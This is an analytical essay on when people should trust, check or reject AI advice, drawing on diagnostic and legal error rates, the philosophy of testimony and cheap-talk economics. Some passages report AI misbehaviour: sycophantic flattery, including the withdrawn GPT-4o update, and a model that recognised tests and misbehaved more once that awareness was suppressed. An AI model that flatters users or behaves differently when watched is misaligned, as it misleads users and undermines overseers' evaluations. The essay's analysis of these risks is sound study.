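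In general, the adviser does better to refuse the AI if the penalty for an AI error, divided by the penalty for an ordinary one, is greater than her error rate alone divided by her error rate with AI. Here the first ratio is 5 and the second is 2.5, so she does better to refuse. The harm to the client affects her choice only if she cares about it. In this example, she would use the AI if she gave a dollar of the client's loss more than a sixth of the weight she gives a dollar of her own.

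Whether real liability has this effect depends on what triggers the penalty. In the court orders that Vaquill describes, the lawyers had mostly failed to verify their citations or to be honest afterwards. In one of them, *Fletcher v. Experian*, a federal appeals court imposed a $2,500 penalty and wrote that a more forthcoming lawyer would probably have received a lesser one. Lawyers can largely avoid these penalties by checking, so the penalties encourage them to check everything. Rejection becomes attractive when a professional expects to be blamed for any error involving AI, however carefully she checked.

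### Error rates by subject

The table gives error rates from five tests. The medical figures are from late 2026, but the legal and news tests are older, and newer systems probably do better.

| Task | Published | AI wrong | People wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing very hard hospital cases | October 2026 | 17% | 64% with references, 78% without |
| Diagnosing typical emergency cases | October 2026 | 20% | 53% |
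| Legal research questions | 2025 | 17–33% | Not measured |
| Questions about the news | October 2025 | 20% with major accuracy problems | Not measured |
| Open problems in geometric analysis | 2026 | 90% | All unsolved beforehand |

Microsoft's study, published in *Science* on 22 October 2026, provides the most useful comparison with humans. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that the company's system, MAI-DxO, worked through 304 difficult cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine*, plus a second set more typical of an emergency department. The system was right in 83 percent of the difficult cases, compared with 36 percent for physicians with textbooks and online references. On the emergency cases, the system scored 80 percent and the physicians 47 percent.

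An earlier version of the study, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), explains the method. The system and the doctors each began with a short description of the patient. They then asked questions and ordered tests through a second AI model, which held the case file and revealed a finding only on request. If they ordered a test that the original case didn't mention, this model made up a plausible result. MAI-DxO was one language model playing a panel of five doctors, including one who looked for evidence against the leading diagnosis and one who objected to expensive tests.

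The doctors in that version were 21 generalists, who spent about 12 minutes on each case without reference materials. In practice, they would have sent many of these patients to a specialist. The study therefore shows that the AI was far more accurate than one generalist working alone in a simulation, but not how it compares with a team of specialists. The gap on typical emergency cases is more relevant to most patients.

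Evidence from real patients supports the same conclusion. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes a study in which researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center gave an OpenAI model the records of patients already treated in the hospital's emergency department. The model matched and often outperformed doctors. Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, praised the paper but pointed out that the model's task was to give a second opinion, not to make decisions in real time or manage a patient.

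The legal figures are harder to interpret. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports hallucination rates of 17 to 33 percent for leading legal research tools, taken from a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues. Yuvaraj cites the same range. These tools look up documents before answering, which makes them invent less but doesn't stop it entirely. The range indicates how much there is to check, but without an error rate for lawyers on the same questions, we can't tell whether a lawyer would do better alone.

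In *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, an audit published by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC in October 2025, journalists from 22 public broadcasters graded about 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news. They found a significant problem in 45 percent of the answers, serious sourcing problems in 31 percent and major accuracy problems in 20 percent. Links to sources don't guarantee accuracy either. Zerhoudi cites an older audit of four AI search engines by Liu and colleagues, in which about a quarter of the citations did not support the sentence they were attached to.

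The usefulness of distrust depends on how easy failures are to identify, as well as on the error rate. Mathematics has by far the highest error rate in the table, but an AI that fails nine times in ten can still be very useful there when its failures are easy to identify. The model that Khaitan and colleagues tested settled about one in ten of the open problems it chose. If a mathematician would need 200 days to settle such a problem alone, a perfect check is worth doing if it takes less than about 20 days (0.1 × 200), and a proof checker usually takes far less. An AI with the same failure rate can also be very useful for code when the tests are good.

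### What counts of court cases can show

The best-known evidence against AI in law is a database of court decisions dealing with material invented by AI, kept by Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher. It held 712 decisions in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 2,334 by 23 November 2026, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

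These numbers don't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many court filings lawyers and litigants prepared with AI. Vaquill counted 361 US entries involving lawyers in 2026, up to 12 October. That is about one entry per 2,800 filings if American lawyers filed a million AI-assisted documents in that time, or one per 139 if they filed 50,000. The true rate is higher in either case, since the database misses false citations that no court noticed or wrote about.

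The count can rise even when the error rate falls. If lawyers used AI ten times as often and the share of filings with invented citations halved, there would still be five times as many bad filings. The total also grows when Charlotin finds old cases. For 2026, Robert gives figures of 462 in the first quarter, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. These add up to 1,390, so more than 200 of the 1,622 cases added since the December count apparently date from earlier years.

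The decline between the first and third quarters is more informative, because the use of AI in law has probably not fallen. Charlotin mainly credits better models and tools, and says of the whole collection, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered." Lawyers may also be checking more, or courts may have stopped writing about every incident.

The same problem affects comparisons between groups. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, Lee (2026) provisionally classifies 64 of his 100 British entries as involving people without a lawyer and 18 as involving lawyers. He warns that this doesn't establish which group makes more errors. We would also need to know how often each group uses AI and how often courts catch its mistakes.

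The database also overrepresents the errors that are easiest to detect. Anyone can discover that a case doesn't exist by searching for it, but someone has to read a real case to find out that a brief misdescribes it. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer whose AI-revised brief contained fabricated quotations. After the other side complained, the lawyer filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but left the false descriptions of the cases in place. If invented cases become rarer but misdescriptions of real ones don't, the database's count will fall faster than the true error rate, and the average check will take longer.

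### From a test result to a reader's own question

A properly measured error rate may still not apply to someone's question, for instance because the test used a different mix of cases. Microsoft's hard test cases included no patients who were healthy or had a harmless condition, so its researchers could not measure how often the system raises a false alarm.

In everyday medicine, where serious illness is rare, most of an AI's alarms can be false even if it catches most serious cases. Suppose 1,000 people have a headache and ten of them have a serious illness. An AI identifies nine of the ten, but also wrongly suggests a serious illness to 5 percent of the other 990, or about 50 people. Only 9 of its 59 alarms, about 15 percent, are right. A test on the ten sick patients alone would have shown 90 percent accuracy.

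The AI may also have less information than it had in the test. In the 2025 version of the Microsoft study, standard AI models were right in 30 to 50 percent of cases when they ordered few tests, and in 70 to 79 percent when they ordered many, at a cost of $4,000 to $7,900 per case. Those models are now old, but a patient who describes her symptoms to a chatbot at home is still much closer to the first situation, since the chatbot can't order a scan. The headline accuracy of 83 percent is for an AI that could order hospital tests.

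*Evaluating LLMs for Dynamic Multimodal Clinical Decision Making* (2026) notes that most medical tests of AI provide all the information at once, whereas doctors in a real clinic get it step by step. Microsoft designed its test to avoid giving the AI everything upfront. "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary," Dominic King, who leads the company's health unit, says in The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026). But the AI in Microsoft's test still got clear answers from a complete case file, while real patients forget details or leave them out.

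Accuracy also depends on the task. In a study described in HealthDay's *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026), leading models were good at giving a final diagnosis but worse at a differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms. People who consult a chatbot about a new symptom need that list, so the score for differential diagnosis is the relevant one for them.

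Because of these differences, published accuracy figures usually overstate how accurate an AI will be for an ordinary user. They can also understate it, because researchers often choose hard questions on purpose, and a system that fails a fifth of those may do much better on routine ones. A reader can get a better estimate by asking the AI a few questions from her own work that she can already answer.

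### Which policy wins where

Whether blanket distrust makes sense for a subject depends mainly on how accurate the AI is compared with what the user would otherwise rely on, and on how long a check takes. The table shows the best policy at the extremes, assuming that a check catches most errors and that errors do real harm.

| | Checking is quick | Checking takes about as long as doing the work |
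|---|---|---|
| AI more accurate than the outside option | Check, or accept if errors are very rare | Accept |
| AI less accurate than the outside option | Check | Ignore |

When advice is quick to check, checking all of it is the best policy, whether or not the AI is better than the user. Code with good tests and mathematics with formal proofs are quick to check. So is a list of legal citations, if the only question is whether the cases exist.

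Blanket rejection is the best policy only where the AI is less accurate than the alternative and checking is slow. This is often true of news for a reader with access to a good news site. She has to read the article to check an AI's summary of it, and by then she no longer needs the summary. A lawyer who knows a field well and needs a complete list of relevant cases is in a similar position.

If the AI is more accurate than its user and checking is slow, blanket distrust does harm. A generalist with a very puzzling patient may be in this position. If she ignores the AI because she can't verify its reasoning, she falls back on judgement that was right in 36 percent of such cases. Very high stakes can still justify a slow check, such as a referral to a specialist, but they don't justify refusing to look at the AI's answer.

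The same subject can appear in several places in the table because the outside option depends on the user. If an AI is right in 83 percent of very hard cases, ignoring its answer can be better than accepting it only for someone more accurate than that, which rules out the generalists in Microsoft's study. If a team of specialists would be right 90 percent of the time, they should prefer their own diagnosis to the AI's when an error is more than about 14 times as bad as the work of making the diagnosis (1 divided by the 0.07 difference in accuracy). They may still want the AI as a second opinion.

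A patient with no doctor has the worst alternative to AI advice, and the advice she gets is also less accurate because she can't supply test results. Suppose the AI is right 40 percent of the time for her, and her own guess would be right 10 percent of the time. She still shouldn't necessarily treat herself based on its diagnosis, because taking the wrong medicine can be worse than taking none. The cost formulas don't account for this, since they assume that every wrong answer does the same harm. She can sensibly rely on the AI for decisions where a mistake does little damage, such as whether to make a long journey to a clinic, and distrust it where a mistake could poison her.

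People without lawyers face a similar choice. Those in Lee's collection may have used AI badly, but many presumably couldn't afford legal advice. A rule that suits a law firm with a research library could leave them with no legal advice. They can quickly check for the worst mistake, citing a case that doesn't exist, by searching a free database.

### Does a small chance of catastrophe justify rejection?

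Some people defend blanket rejection even where AI is usually better. Suppose a medical chatbot saves its users a few minutes each time but gives fatal advice once in 100,000 answers. They argue that nobody should use it, because a death is so much worse than a few lost minutes.

Deciding without the AI can be fatal too. If a is the chance of catastrophe with the AI, h is the chance without it and C is the loss, rejecting the AI makes sense only if (a − h)C is greater than everything else the AI saves. If a is smaller than h, a larger C strengthens the case for using the AI. In Microsoft's hard cases, generalists with references missed 64 diagnoses in a hundred and the AI missed 17. If one in ten missed diagnoses were fatal with either method, refusing the AI would raise deaths from about 1.7 to 6.4 per hundred patients. This leaves out any harm from treating people for diseases they don't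 have.

Calling the loss infinite doesn't help either, because both options then have an infinite expected loss and expected value can't rank them. The natural alternative is to choose the option with the smaller chance of catastrophe, which again requires a comparison with the outside option.

A better version of the argument is that we have long experience of how doctors fail but very little of how a new AI system does, and we learn almost nothing about rare disasters from tests of ordinary size. If an AI made a catastrophic error in 1 percent of cases, a test with 304 cases would still have about a 5 percent chance of finding none (0.99 to the power of 304). An AI can therefore perform much better than a doctor on average but cause disasters more often, without anyone having found out yet. That is a good reason for caution about new systems, but it weakens as people use them and record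 the results.

The stakes also depend on how many people share an error. Suppose 1,000 clinics each have a 1 percent chance of mishandling a new disease. If they decide independently, about ten will get it wrong. If they all follow the same AI, which has a 1 percent chance of being wrong about the disease, the average is still ten, but there is a 1 percent chance that all 1,000 fail together. A single patient has no reason to care about the difference, since the risk is 1 percent either way, but a health ministry does, because ten failing clinics can send their patients to the others and that is impossible if every clinic fails. This supports keeping some clinics independent of the AI, or using several different systems, more than it supports rejecting AI everywhere.

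Someone who fears a specific error can often check for that error alone. A nurse may be unable to verify an AI's whole treatment plan, but she can look up the maximum dose of each drug in a minute or two. The chance of a fatal overdose is a reason for her to check the doses every time, even if she accepts the rest of the plan.

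## Whether doubt should be the default toward an unproven source

Error rates help a user only if someone has measured them for questions like hers. She may be using a system that came out last week, or asking something that no test covers. She then needs a default, either to believe the answer unless something seems wrong or to doubt it until she has a reason to believe it. Philosophers have long debated the same choice about what other people tell us.

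### Trusting people we know nothing about

Philosophers call it testimony when a speaker tells someone something and represents it as true, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*. Both a stranger's directions and a witness's evidence in court qualify. Hardly anyone in the debate denies that we gain knowledge this way. Gelfert (2018), in *Testimony*, quotes David Hume's remark that no kind of reasoning is "more common, more useful, and even necessary to human life". Philosophers disagree about what makes beliefs based on testimony reasonable.

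Reductionists hold that a hearer needs reasons for trust that don't come from testimony. Hume thought we get these reasons from experience, because we have often compared reports with the facts. Elizabeth Fricker, a modern defender of the view, expects hearers to watch each speaker for signs of dishonesty or incompetence.

Anti-reductionists think we can trust what someone says without separate evidence that they are reliable. Thomas Reid wrote in 1764 that God gave people a tendency to speak the truth and a matching tendency to believe what they hear. *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010) describes how later philosophers, including Tony Coady, argue instead that words could hardly have acquired stable shared meanings if most statements were false. Tyler Burge holds that we are entitled to accept anything intelligible that someone presents as true, unless we have stronger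 reasons not to.

The main argument against reductionism is that nobody has checked enough reports in person to establish that people are generally reliable. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, is not sure this is right. Small children mostly hear adults talk about things both can see, such as the cat or the toy under the piano, which may give them good evidence that speakers tend to know what they are talking about. He also points out that evidence about the speaker matters whether or not reductionism is right. If you sit in a parked car with your eyes closed while someone describes the passing traffic, you may well be entitled to believe him until you open your eyes and find that he is wearing a blindfold.

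Burge's principle would let the house seller believe a chatbot's answer about her tax exemption unless she had a reason to doubt it. Most users already have one, since chatbots are well known for stating wrong answers confidently. Fricker's view is that she should not believe the answer until she has evidence about the system. But that evidence may be better than any she has about a stranger, because researchers can put thousands of questions to an AI and count the mistakes. Reductionists like Fricker and anti-reductionists like Burge can therefore both trust a system that has done well in tests and doubt one known for errors. They give different advice mainly when she has no evidence either way.

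Even then, reductionism does not support blanket rejection. It is a view about when she may believe an answer, and she can use an answer as a lead without believing it. A chatbot that names the right IRS publication saves her a search, even if she doesn't believe its summary.

### Whether AI output is testimony

The case for default trust may not extend to AI, because Reid's argument concerns human nature and Coady's concerns the people who keep a language going. *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025), a forum post about large language models (LLMs), argues that when people share words, they care mainly about the thinking that produced them, and that LLM text has no thinking of the relevant kind behind it. It concludes that nobody should share such text as if a person had written it.

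Other philosophers want to keep the word "testimony" for AI. *How is "AI testimony" possible?* defends the idea of AI testimony and rejects the philosopher Ori Freiman's intermediate category, "quasi-testimony", as unnecessary. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, a master's thesis at Virginia Tech, recommends modeling AI as a human testifier, where appropriate, to answer questions about how people learn from it. Such a model can be useful without being literally true, but it can't show that a chatbot deserves the trust we give people by default.

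Some philosophers compare AI output to what Harry Frankfurt called bullshit, meaning statements made without concern for whether they are true. The University of Kent's *Learning from AI's Bullshit* explains that a bullshitter just wants to sound knowledgeable, unlike a liar, who has to care about the truth enough to hide it. In *Output first*, Wyatt (2026) judges the text instead of the process behind it and concludes that only some language model output is bullshit.

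Indifference to truth would undermine trust based on a speaker's sincerity, but the output could still be accurate. We trust a thermometer because someone has tested it. If AI is more like an instrument than a witness, the reductionist is right to demand evidence before trusting it. We would then have no reason to believe an untested system, but might have strong reason to believe a tested one, whatever we call its output.

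### How a novice can judge an expert

Goldman asks how a novice can choose between two experts who contradict each other when she can't judge the subject herself. He lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials, interests and track records. The house seller could use the same list to choose between a chatbot and an accountant who disagree.

An argument can persuade a novice directly if she can see that its premises are true and support the conclusion. This works equally well when the argument comes from an AI, but expert arguments usually contain premises that a novice can't assess. Goldman suggests that she can still learn something from how a debate between experts goes. If one expert answers every objection and the other never does, superior knowledge may be the best explanation. He is more doubtful about quick and smooth replies, because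 a well-coached witness can produce those too. A chatbot replies quickly and smoothly to nearly everything, including objections to a wrong answer, so its performance in an argument is a poor guide to what it knows.

Credentials let people rely on other experts, who certify that someone has mastered a field's methods and basic facts. The nearest equivalent for AI is a test score or a regulator's approval. But a person's exam result is informative partly because people who pass can usually do related work. An AI can get a near-perfect quiz score and still make serious mistakes on related tasks, as NerdWallet's tax test showed.

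To show how interests can bias experts, Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs. It found unfavourable conclusions in 38 percent of the studies funded by non-profit organisations and 5 percent of those funded by drug companies. Companies may have chosen to fund research on their most promising drugs, so the gap need not mean that anyone lied. A reader still has reason to treat a favourable result differently depending on who paid for it. She can apply the same test to an AI by asking who runs it and how they make money. A bias that runs through a whole field is harder to notice, because the other experts she might consult share it.

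Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the best evidence of all. Even a novice who can't judge an expert's present answers can often judge past ones, because many answers become easy to check later. Few people in 2000 could work out whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will know. Likewise, a taxpayer eventually hears from the IRS, and a programmer finds out whether the code runs.

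An AI's record may belong to a system that no longer exists, because developers replace their models every few months, often under the same product name. A person's record usually doesn't have this weakness. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* casts doubt on whether assessing experts in Goldman's way reliably leads novices to better-justified judgements. This doubt has less force where independent researchers have already scored the AI on similar questions, because the user only has to find the result, not work it out.

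### Why agreement between models is weak evidence

A user who doubts one chatbot can easily ask another. Goldman shows why the second chatbot's agreement may add very little evidence. Suppose a guru has followers who believe whatever he believes. The followers are exactly as reliable as the guru, but their opinions add no evidence for someone who has already heard his.

The same result holds for less devoted followers. Let H be the claim in question, and suppose that expert X believes it. Learning that Y believes it too should raise your confidence only if

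P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is true) > P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is false).

If Y agrees with X 80 percent of the time whether X is right or wrong, Y's agreement is no evidence that X is right. To count as evidence, Y's agreement has to be more likely when X is right than when X is wrong.

Models trained on much the same text are likely to share mistakes. Suppose two chatbots each answer 80 percent of yes-or-no tax questions correctly, and "yes" and "no" are equally likely to be correct before the taxpayer asks. If their errors were independent and both answered "yes", that answer would have a 94 percent chance of being right (odds of 4 × 4 = 16 to 1). Suppose instead that the second chatbot gives the same answer as the first in 95 percent of the cases where the first is right and in 80 percent of the cases where it is wrong. Each is still right 80 percent of the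 time, but their agreement raises the chance that the answer is right only from 80 to about 83 percent.

Disagreement is more useful, because the taxpayer then knows that she should look further. These two chatbots disagree on 8 percent of questions, and each is right in half of those cases. But asking the second chatbot catches only 20 percent of the first one's errors, whereas it would catch 80 percent if their errors were independent.

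Goldman describes two ways a second opinion can become more independent of the first. The second source may reach the conclusion by a separate route, as a second eyewitness does, or may examine the first source's reasons critically enough that it would have rejected them if they were bad. A second chatbot that looks up the official rules therefore provides better support than one that answers from memory, even if both come from the same company.

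David Coady's *When experts disagree* objects that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that Goldman's formal argument depends on an illegitimate assumption. A follower's agreement with his guru might be some evidence for the guru's view if the follower chose him carefully. Similarly, if a hospital tests ten AI systems and adopts one, its choice is evidence in favour of that system even if the hospital then repeats whatever the system suggests. Agreement between two chatbots with overlapping training data does not reflect any such choice.

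### Vigilance in place of a fixed default

Sperber and colleagues reject both blind trust and general suspicion. They argue that people have mental mechanisms for "epistemic vigilance", which check for signs of misinformation as we listen. They compare this to walking down a crowded street, where we trust strangers not to bump into us but still watch where they are going, and pay more attention when someone looks drunk or aggressive. On this view, vigilance is the opposite of blind trust and makes trust possible.

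Experiments have given conflicting evidence on whether people believe first and doubt later. Daniel Gilbert and colleagues showed participants statements about Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. Participants who were distracted during the signal tended to remember false statements as true. Sperber and colleagues reply that participants had no reason to care what a Monishna was. Hasson and colleagues found no automatic acceptance when they used statements whose falsehood would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father".

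This may partly explain why people copied so many wrong answers about films in the experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, since most people care about as little about the colour of a team's uniform as about the meaning of a Hopi word. But paying people for accuracy reduced the copying only modestly, so lack of interest is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

According to Sperber and colleagues, a reliable informant must be competent and must intend to share what she knows, which they call benevolence. Both depend on the subject and the circumstances. You might trust Joan about Japanese prints, for instance, but less so when she is selling one. Judging each case separately takes effort, so people often rely on general impressions. In one study, trustworthiness ratings from participants who saw a face for a tenth of a second had a correlation of 0.73 with ratings from others who had unlimited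 time. People are also bad at detecting lies from behaviour, including lies told by three-year-olds.

Vigilance toward AI therefore has to depend on better evidence than how the AI comes across, such as the subject, the system's record and the interests of whoever runs it. Sperber and colleagues consider interests a greater danger than honest mistakes in human communication, because other people make such mistakes no more often than we do but may gain from misleading us.

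### Advice from someone with other aims

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, study an adviser who knows something the listener doesn't and whose interests differ from hers. The advice is what economists call cheap talk, meaning the adviser gives up nothing by offering it and the listener can't check it before she acts.

Suppose a company that sells tax help runs a free chatbot that advises customers how much to buy. The right amount for a customer is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $1,000, and the company wants her to spend $50 more. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between what she spends and what that side prefers. If she took each recommendation literally, the company would add $50 to all of them. If she subtracted $50 to compensate, it would add more. Exact recommendations therefore can't be credible, even though the company and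 the customer want nearly the same thing.

Vague advice can be credible. Suppose the chatbot recommends "a little" to people who need up to $133 of help, "a moderate amount" to those who need between $133 and $467, and "a lot" to the rest. A customer who knows these ranges spends the midpoint of the one that matches her advice, which is $67, $300 or $733. If she needs exactly $133, the company would prefer that she spend $183, which is equally far from $67 and $300. The company therefore gains nothing by exaggerating to her, and it would lose by exaggerating to anyone who needs less.

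According to *Cheap Talk*, a set of MIT lecture notes (Wolitzky 2024), such a boundary requires each range to be wider than the one below it by four times the bias. If b is the bias as a share of the whole scale and the lowest of N ranges has width x, the widths add up to Nx + 2N(N − 1)b, which must equal 1. Since x has to be positive, N messages are possible only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1. The table gives the best result for several levels of bias. The typical error is the square root of the average squared difference between what she spends and what she should spend.

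| Company's bias | b | Most messages possible | Customer's typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 1/100 | 7 | $57 |
| $50 | 1/20 | 3 | $126 |
| $100 | 1/10 | 2 | $176 |
| $250 | 1/4 | 1 | $289 |

At a bias of $250, the upper of two ranges would have to be $1,000 wider than the lower, which leaves no room for the lower one. The chatbot can then credibly send only one message, so its advice is the same for everyone and contains no information. The customer does best to ignore it and spend $500, the average. This is the clearest theoretical case for blanket rejection, and it holds even if the adviser makes no mistakes.

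When the adviser's bias is smaller, rejection makes both sides worse off, and it can also sustain itself. Wolitzky notes that every game of this kind has a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the listener ignores the messages, so the adviser has no reason to make them informative. This is true even if the two have identical interests.

The threshold of 1/4 depends on the model. Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007), in *Noisy talk*, show that if messages are sometimes randomly replaced on the way, some communication is possible up to a bias of 1/2. The listener knows that a low recommendation may be an error, so she adjusts it up toward the average, as the adviser wants. That makes the adviser more willing to send low recommendations honestly.

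What the adviser wants also matters more than how strongly he wants it. In an example Wolitzky takes from Chakraborty and Harbaugh, a seller with two products wants the buyer to choose one but doesn't care which, so he can credibly tell her which is better for her. This raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3, and both gain. Similarly, a shopping chatbot could compare two kettles reliably but give bad advice about whether anyone needs a new one. If it earned a higher commission on one of the kettles, its comparison would become less credible too.

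### How well the model fits AI systems

The model assumes an adviser who chooses messages deliberately and a listener who knows how biased the adviser is. A language model may not intend to mislead, but training can bias its answers in a similar way if it rewards something other than being right. Users rarely know how large the bias is, so they can't correct for it as the customer does.

Flattery is the best-documented example. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, within days of releasing it because it agreed with users and praised them too readily. OpenAI partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did. Participants also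 rated the flattering answers as better and trusted them more, which gives companies a commercial reason to keep some flattery. The models tested are now old, so the size of the effect may have changed.

Flattery makes a chatbot's praise much less informative than its criticism. Suppose a chatbot approves of 90 percent of good business plans and 60 percent of bad ones. If a plan has an even chance of being good, approval raises the chance to only 60 percent, while criticism lowers it to 20 percent. The user has good reason to discount praise and take criticism seriously, which a blanket policy would prevent. She can also present the plan as someone else's, so the chatbot has no opinion of hers to agree with.

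Commercial influence is closer to the Crawford–Sobel model, because the company that earns the money also controls the system. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States in early 2026 and said the ads would not influence its answers. A user can't easily confirm this from the answers she gets. This gives her the most reason to doubt advice about purchases and little reason to doubt answers that don't benefit any advertiser, such as the date of a battle.

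Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes remarked that it was probably being tested. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of this idea, it misbehaved more often in some of the tests. These tests involved misconduct in staged situations, not wrong answers to factual questions, and the finding doesn't show that the model was hiding bad intentions. It does weaken the evidence Goldman prefers, a track record, because results from tests support trust only if the system behaves the same way in ordinary use.

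### When a good record on small matters is not enough

Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, models someone who must decide whether to trust an adviser whose motives are uncertain. The adviser benefits from building a reputation by giving accurate and valuable information, and sometimes benefits from exploiting that reputation.

Suppose a dishonest adviser could gain $10 by misleading a client on each of many small questions, or $1,000 by misleading her on one large question later, and the client would dismiss him as soon as she caught him. He does best to answer the small questions honestly. An honest adviser would do the same, so a hundred good answers don't help the client tell which kind she has. When the large question comes, the dishonest adviser has much to gain by misleading her and little future business to lose.

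Deliberate deception can make a record on small matters a poor guide to large ones only if the source, or whoever controls it, has different aims from the user, can tell large matters from small ones, and gains more from misleading her on the large ones. An honest but unreliable chatbot doesn't meet these conditions. Its mistakes don't depend on how much she stands to lose, so its record carries over to large questions of the same kind and difficulty, though it carries over badly if the large questions are harder.

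People often deal with an unknown partner by starting small. Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020), in *Starting small to communicate*, analyse repeated cheap talk in which one side can control how much is at stake. When the potential conflict of interest is large, the stakes in the equilibria they study rise over time. Starting small limits early losses and exposes a partner who cheats at the first chance, but it doesn't protect against one who is willing to wait.

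Checks on an AI are more informative when the system can't easily distinguish small matters from large ones, or tests from real use. A company that uses an AI to approve payments could check a random sample of real approvals, including large ones, after the system has decided. A system that behaved well only in recognisable tests would then have no way to detect which approvals would be checked.

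### Checkable advice from a suspect source

If a user can check an answer herself, she may not need to trust its source at all. She can check a factorisation by multiplying the factors, even if it came from a proven liar. Sperber and colleagues distinguish vigilance toward the source from vigilance toward the content, and cite Paul Grice's observation that someone who presents a logical argument expects the premises to persuade us, not his authority. The Crawford–Sobel result doesn't apply to advice the user can check, because it assumes that the listener can't check.

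This is a strong reply to anyone who would reject AI advice just because of who made the system, but it has limits. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models of verifiable disclosure, in which a speaker can't lie but can leave things out. A chatbot that recommends a pension fund might describe the fund's returns accurately but omit its high fees. The user therefore has to check the recommendation as well as the stated facts, for instance by looking up the fees of three competing funds.

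A hostile source's errors may also be harder to find than honest ones. The taxpayer's five-minute check was worthwhile because it caught nine in ten wrong answers. If someone had designed the wrong answers to pass the check and it caught only one in ten, she would spend an average of 60 minutes in total with checking, compared with 50 working alone. The check is worthwhile only if it catches more than 30 percent of the errors. She therefore needs to know how well it works against deliberate deception, and she can't learn that from a detection rate measured on honest mistakes. Multiplying two proposed factors catches every false factorization, even from a hostile source, but a quick search for a quoted sentence can miss a misleading omission every time.

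## Fixed rules compared with case-by-case judgement

Judging each answer and source on its merits takes effort, and people often do it badly. A fixed rule saves that effort but gives the wrong result in some cases. Lawyers and psychologists were comparing the two approaches long before people had to decide whether to trust chatbots.

### When a crude rule wins

In *Rules and the Rule of Law*, Schauer (1991) describes a rule as a generalisation that people follow even where it gives the wrong result. A minimum driving age of sixteen keeps some responsible fifteen-year-olds off the road and lets some reckless seventeen-year-olds onto it. An official who waived the limit whenever it seemed unfair would be treating it as a rule of thumb, and the outcome would depend on how well she judged teenagers.

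Schauer argues for rules because anyone who makes exceptions to them will make some by mistake. He asks whether it is wrong to prefer a procedure that makes six mistakes in a thousand to one that makes ten. Someone can always point to one of the six and say that an exception would have prevented it, but allowing exceptions may be what raises the total to ten. He would weigh errors by their harm as well as their number, and he doesn't claim that rules are always better.

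Let g be the share of cases in which a person makes a good exception to the rule, and G the average gain from one. Let b be the share in which she makes a bad exception, B the average loss from one, and D the cost of thinking about each case. Case-by-case judgement beats the rule only if

gG > D + bB.

For the taxpayer who needs 40 minutes to check an answer, the best blanket policy is to ignore the chatbot and spend an average of 50 minutes on each question. She could instead read each answer and accept those that seem sound. Accepting a right answer saves her 50 minutes, and accepting a wrong one adds 250 (300 minutes of repairs, minus the 50 she would have spent without the chatbot).

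If the chatbot is right 80 percent of the time and she accepts 60 percent of its right answers, she gains 0.8 × 0.6 × 50 = 24 minutes per question, or 22 after subtracting an assumed two minutes for forming a view. If wrong answers look as sound as right ones, she also accepts 60 percent of those and loses 0.2 × 0.6 × 250 = 30 minutes, so the rule is better by 8 minutes. If she accepts only 20 percent of the wrong answers, she loses 10 minutes, and using her judgement is better than the rule by 12 minutes. The two are equal when she accepts 44 percent of the wrong answers.

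A rule also moves the effort to a time when it is less of a burden. *Second-Order Decisions* (Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit, 1999) points out that some strategies take a lot of work beforehand and very little when the decision comes. If the taxpayer spends an hour choosing a rule and then applies it to 200 questions, the time spent choosing averages 18 seconds per question.

Simple rules can be more accurate as well as quicker. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has argued that a heuristic using one or two cues often predicts new cases as well as a method that weighs everything, because the more complex method also fits chance patterns in the old cases. If a chatbot is right 80 percent of the time in each of ten subjects, and a user asks it five questions in each, it will on average have a perfect record in about three subjects and at least two errors in two or three others. A user who adjusts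 her trust to this record will rely on the chatbot too much in some subjects and too little in others. She would avoid this mistake by treating all ten alike.

### When the rule-maker is biased

A rule carries the biases of whoever writes it. Schauer, in *Do Cases Make Bad Law?*, argues that judges who make a general rule while deciding a particular case tend to assume that the case is typical. He links this to the availability heuristic, which is judging how common something is by how easily an example comes to mind. For instance, people buying insurance a week after a hurricane overestimate the chance of another. A law firm that bans AI the week one of its partners files an invented citation is probably making the same mistake.

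Some psychologists think this habit is less harmful. Schauer cites Gary Klein, who describes heuristics as a strength in practical settings in a volume Gigerenzer co-edited. But the AI errors people remember best are a poor sample of AI advice, because the news covers cases that an AI invented and not its routine correct answers.

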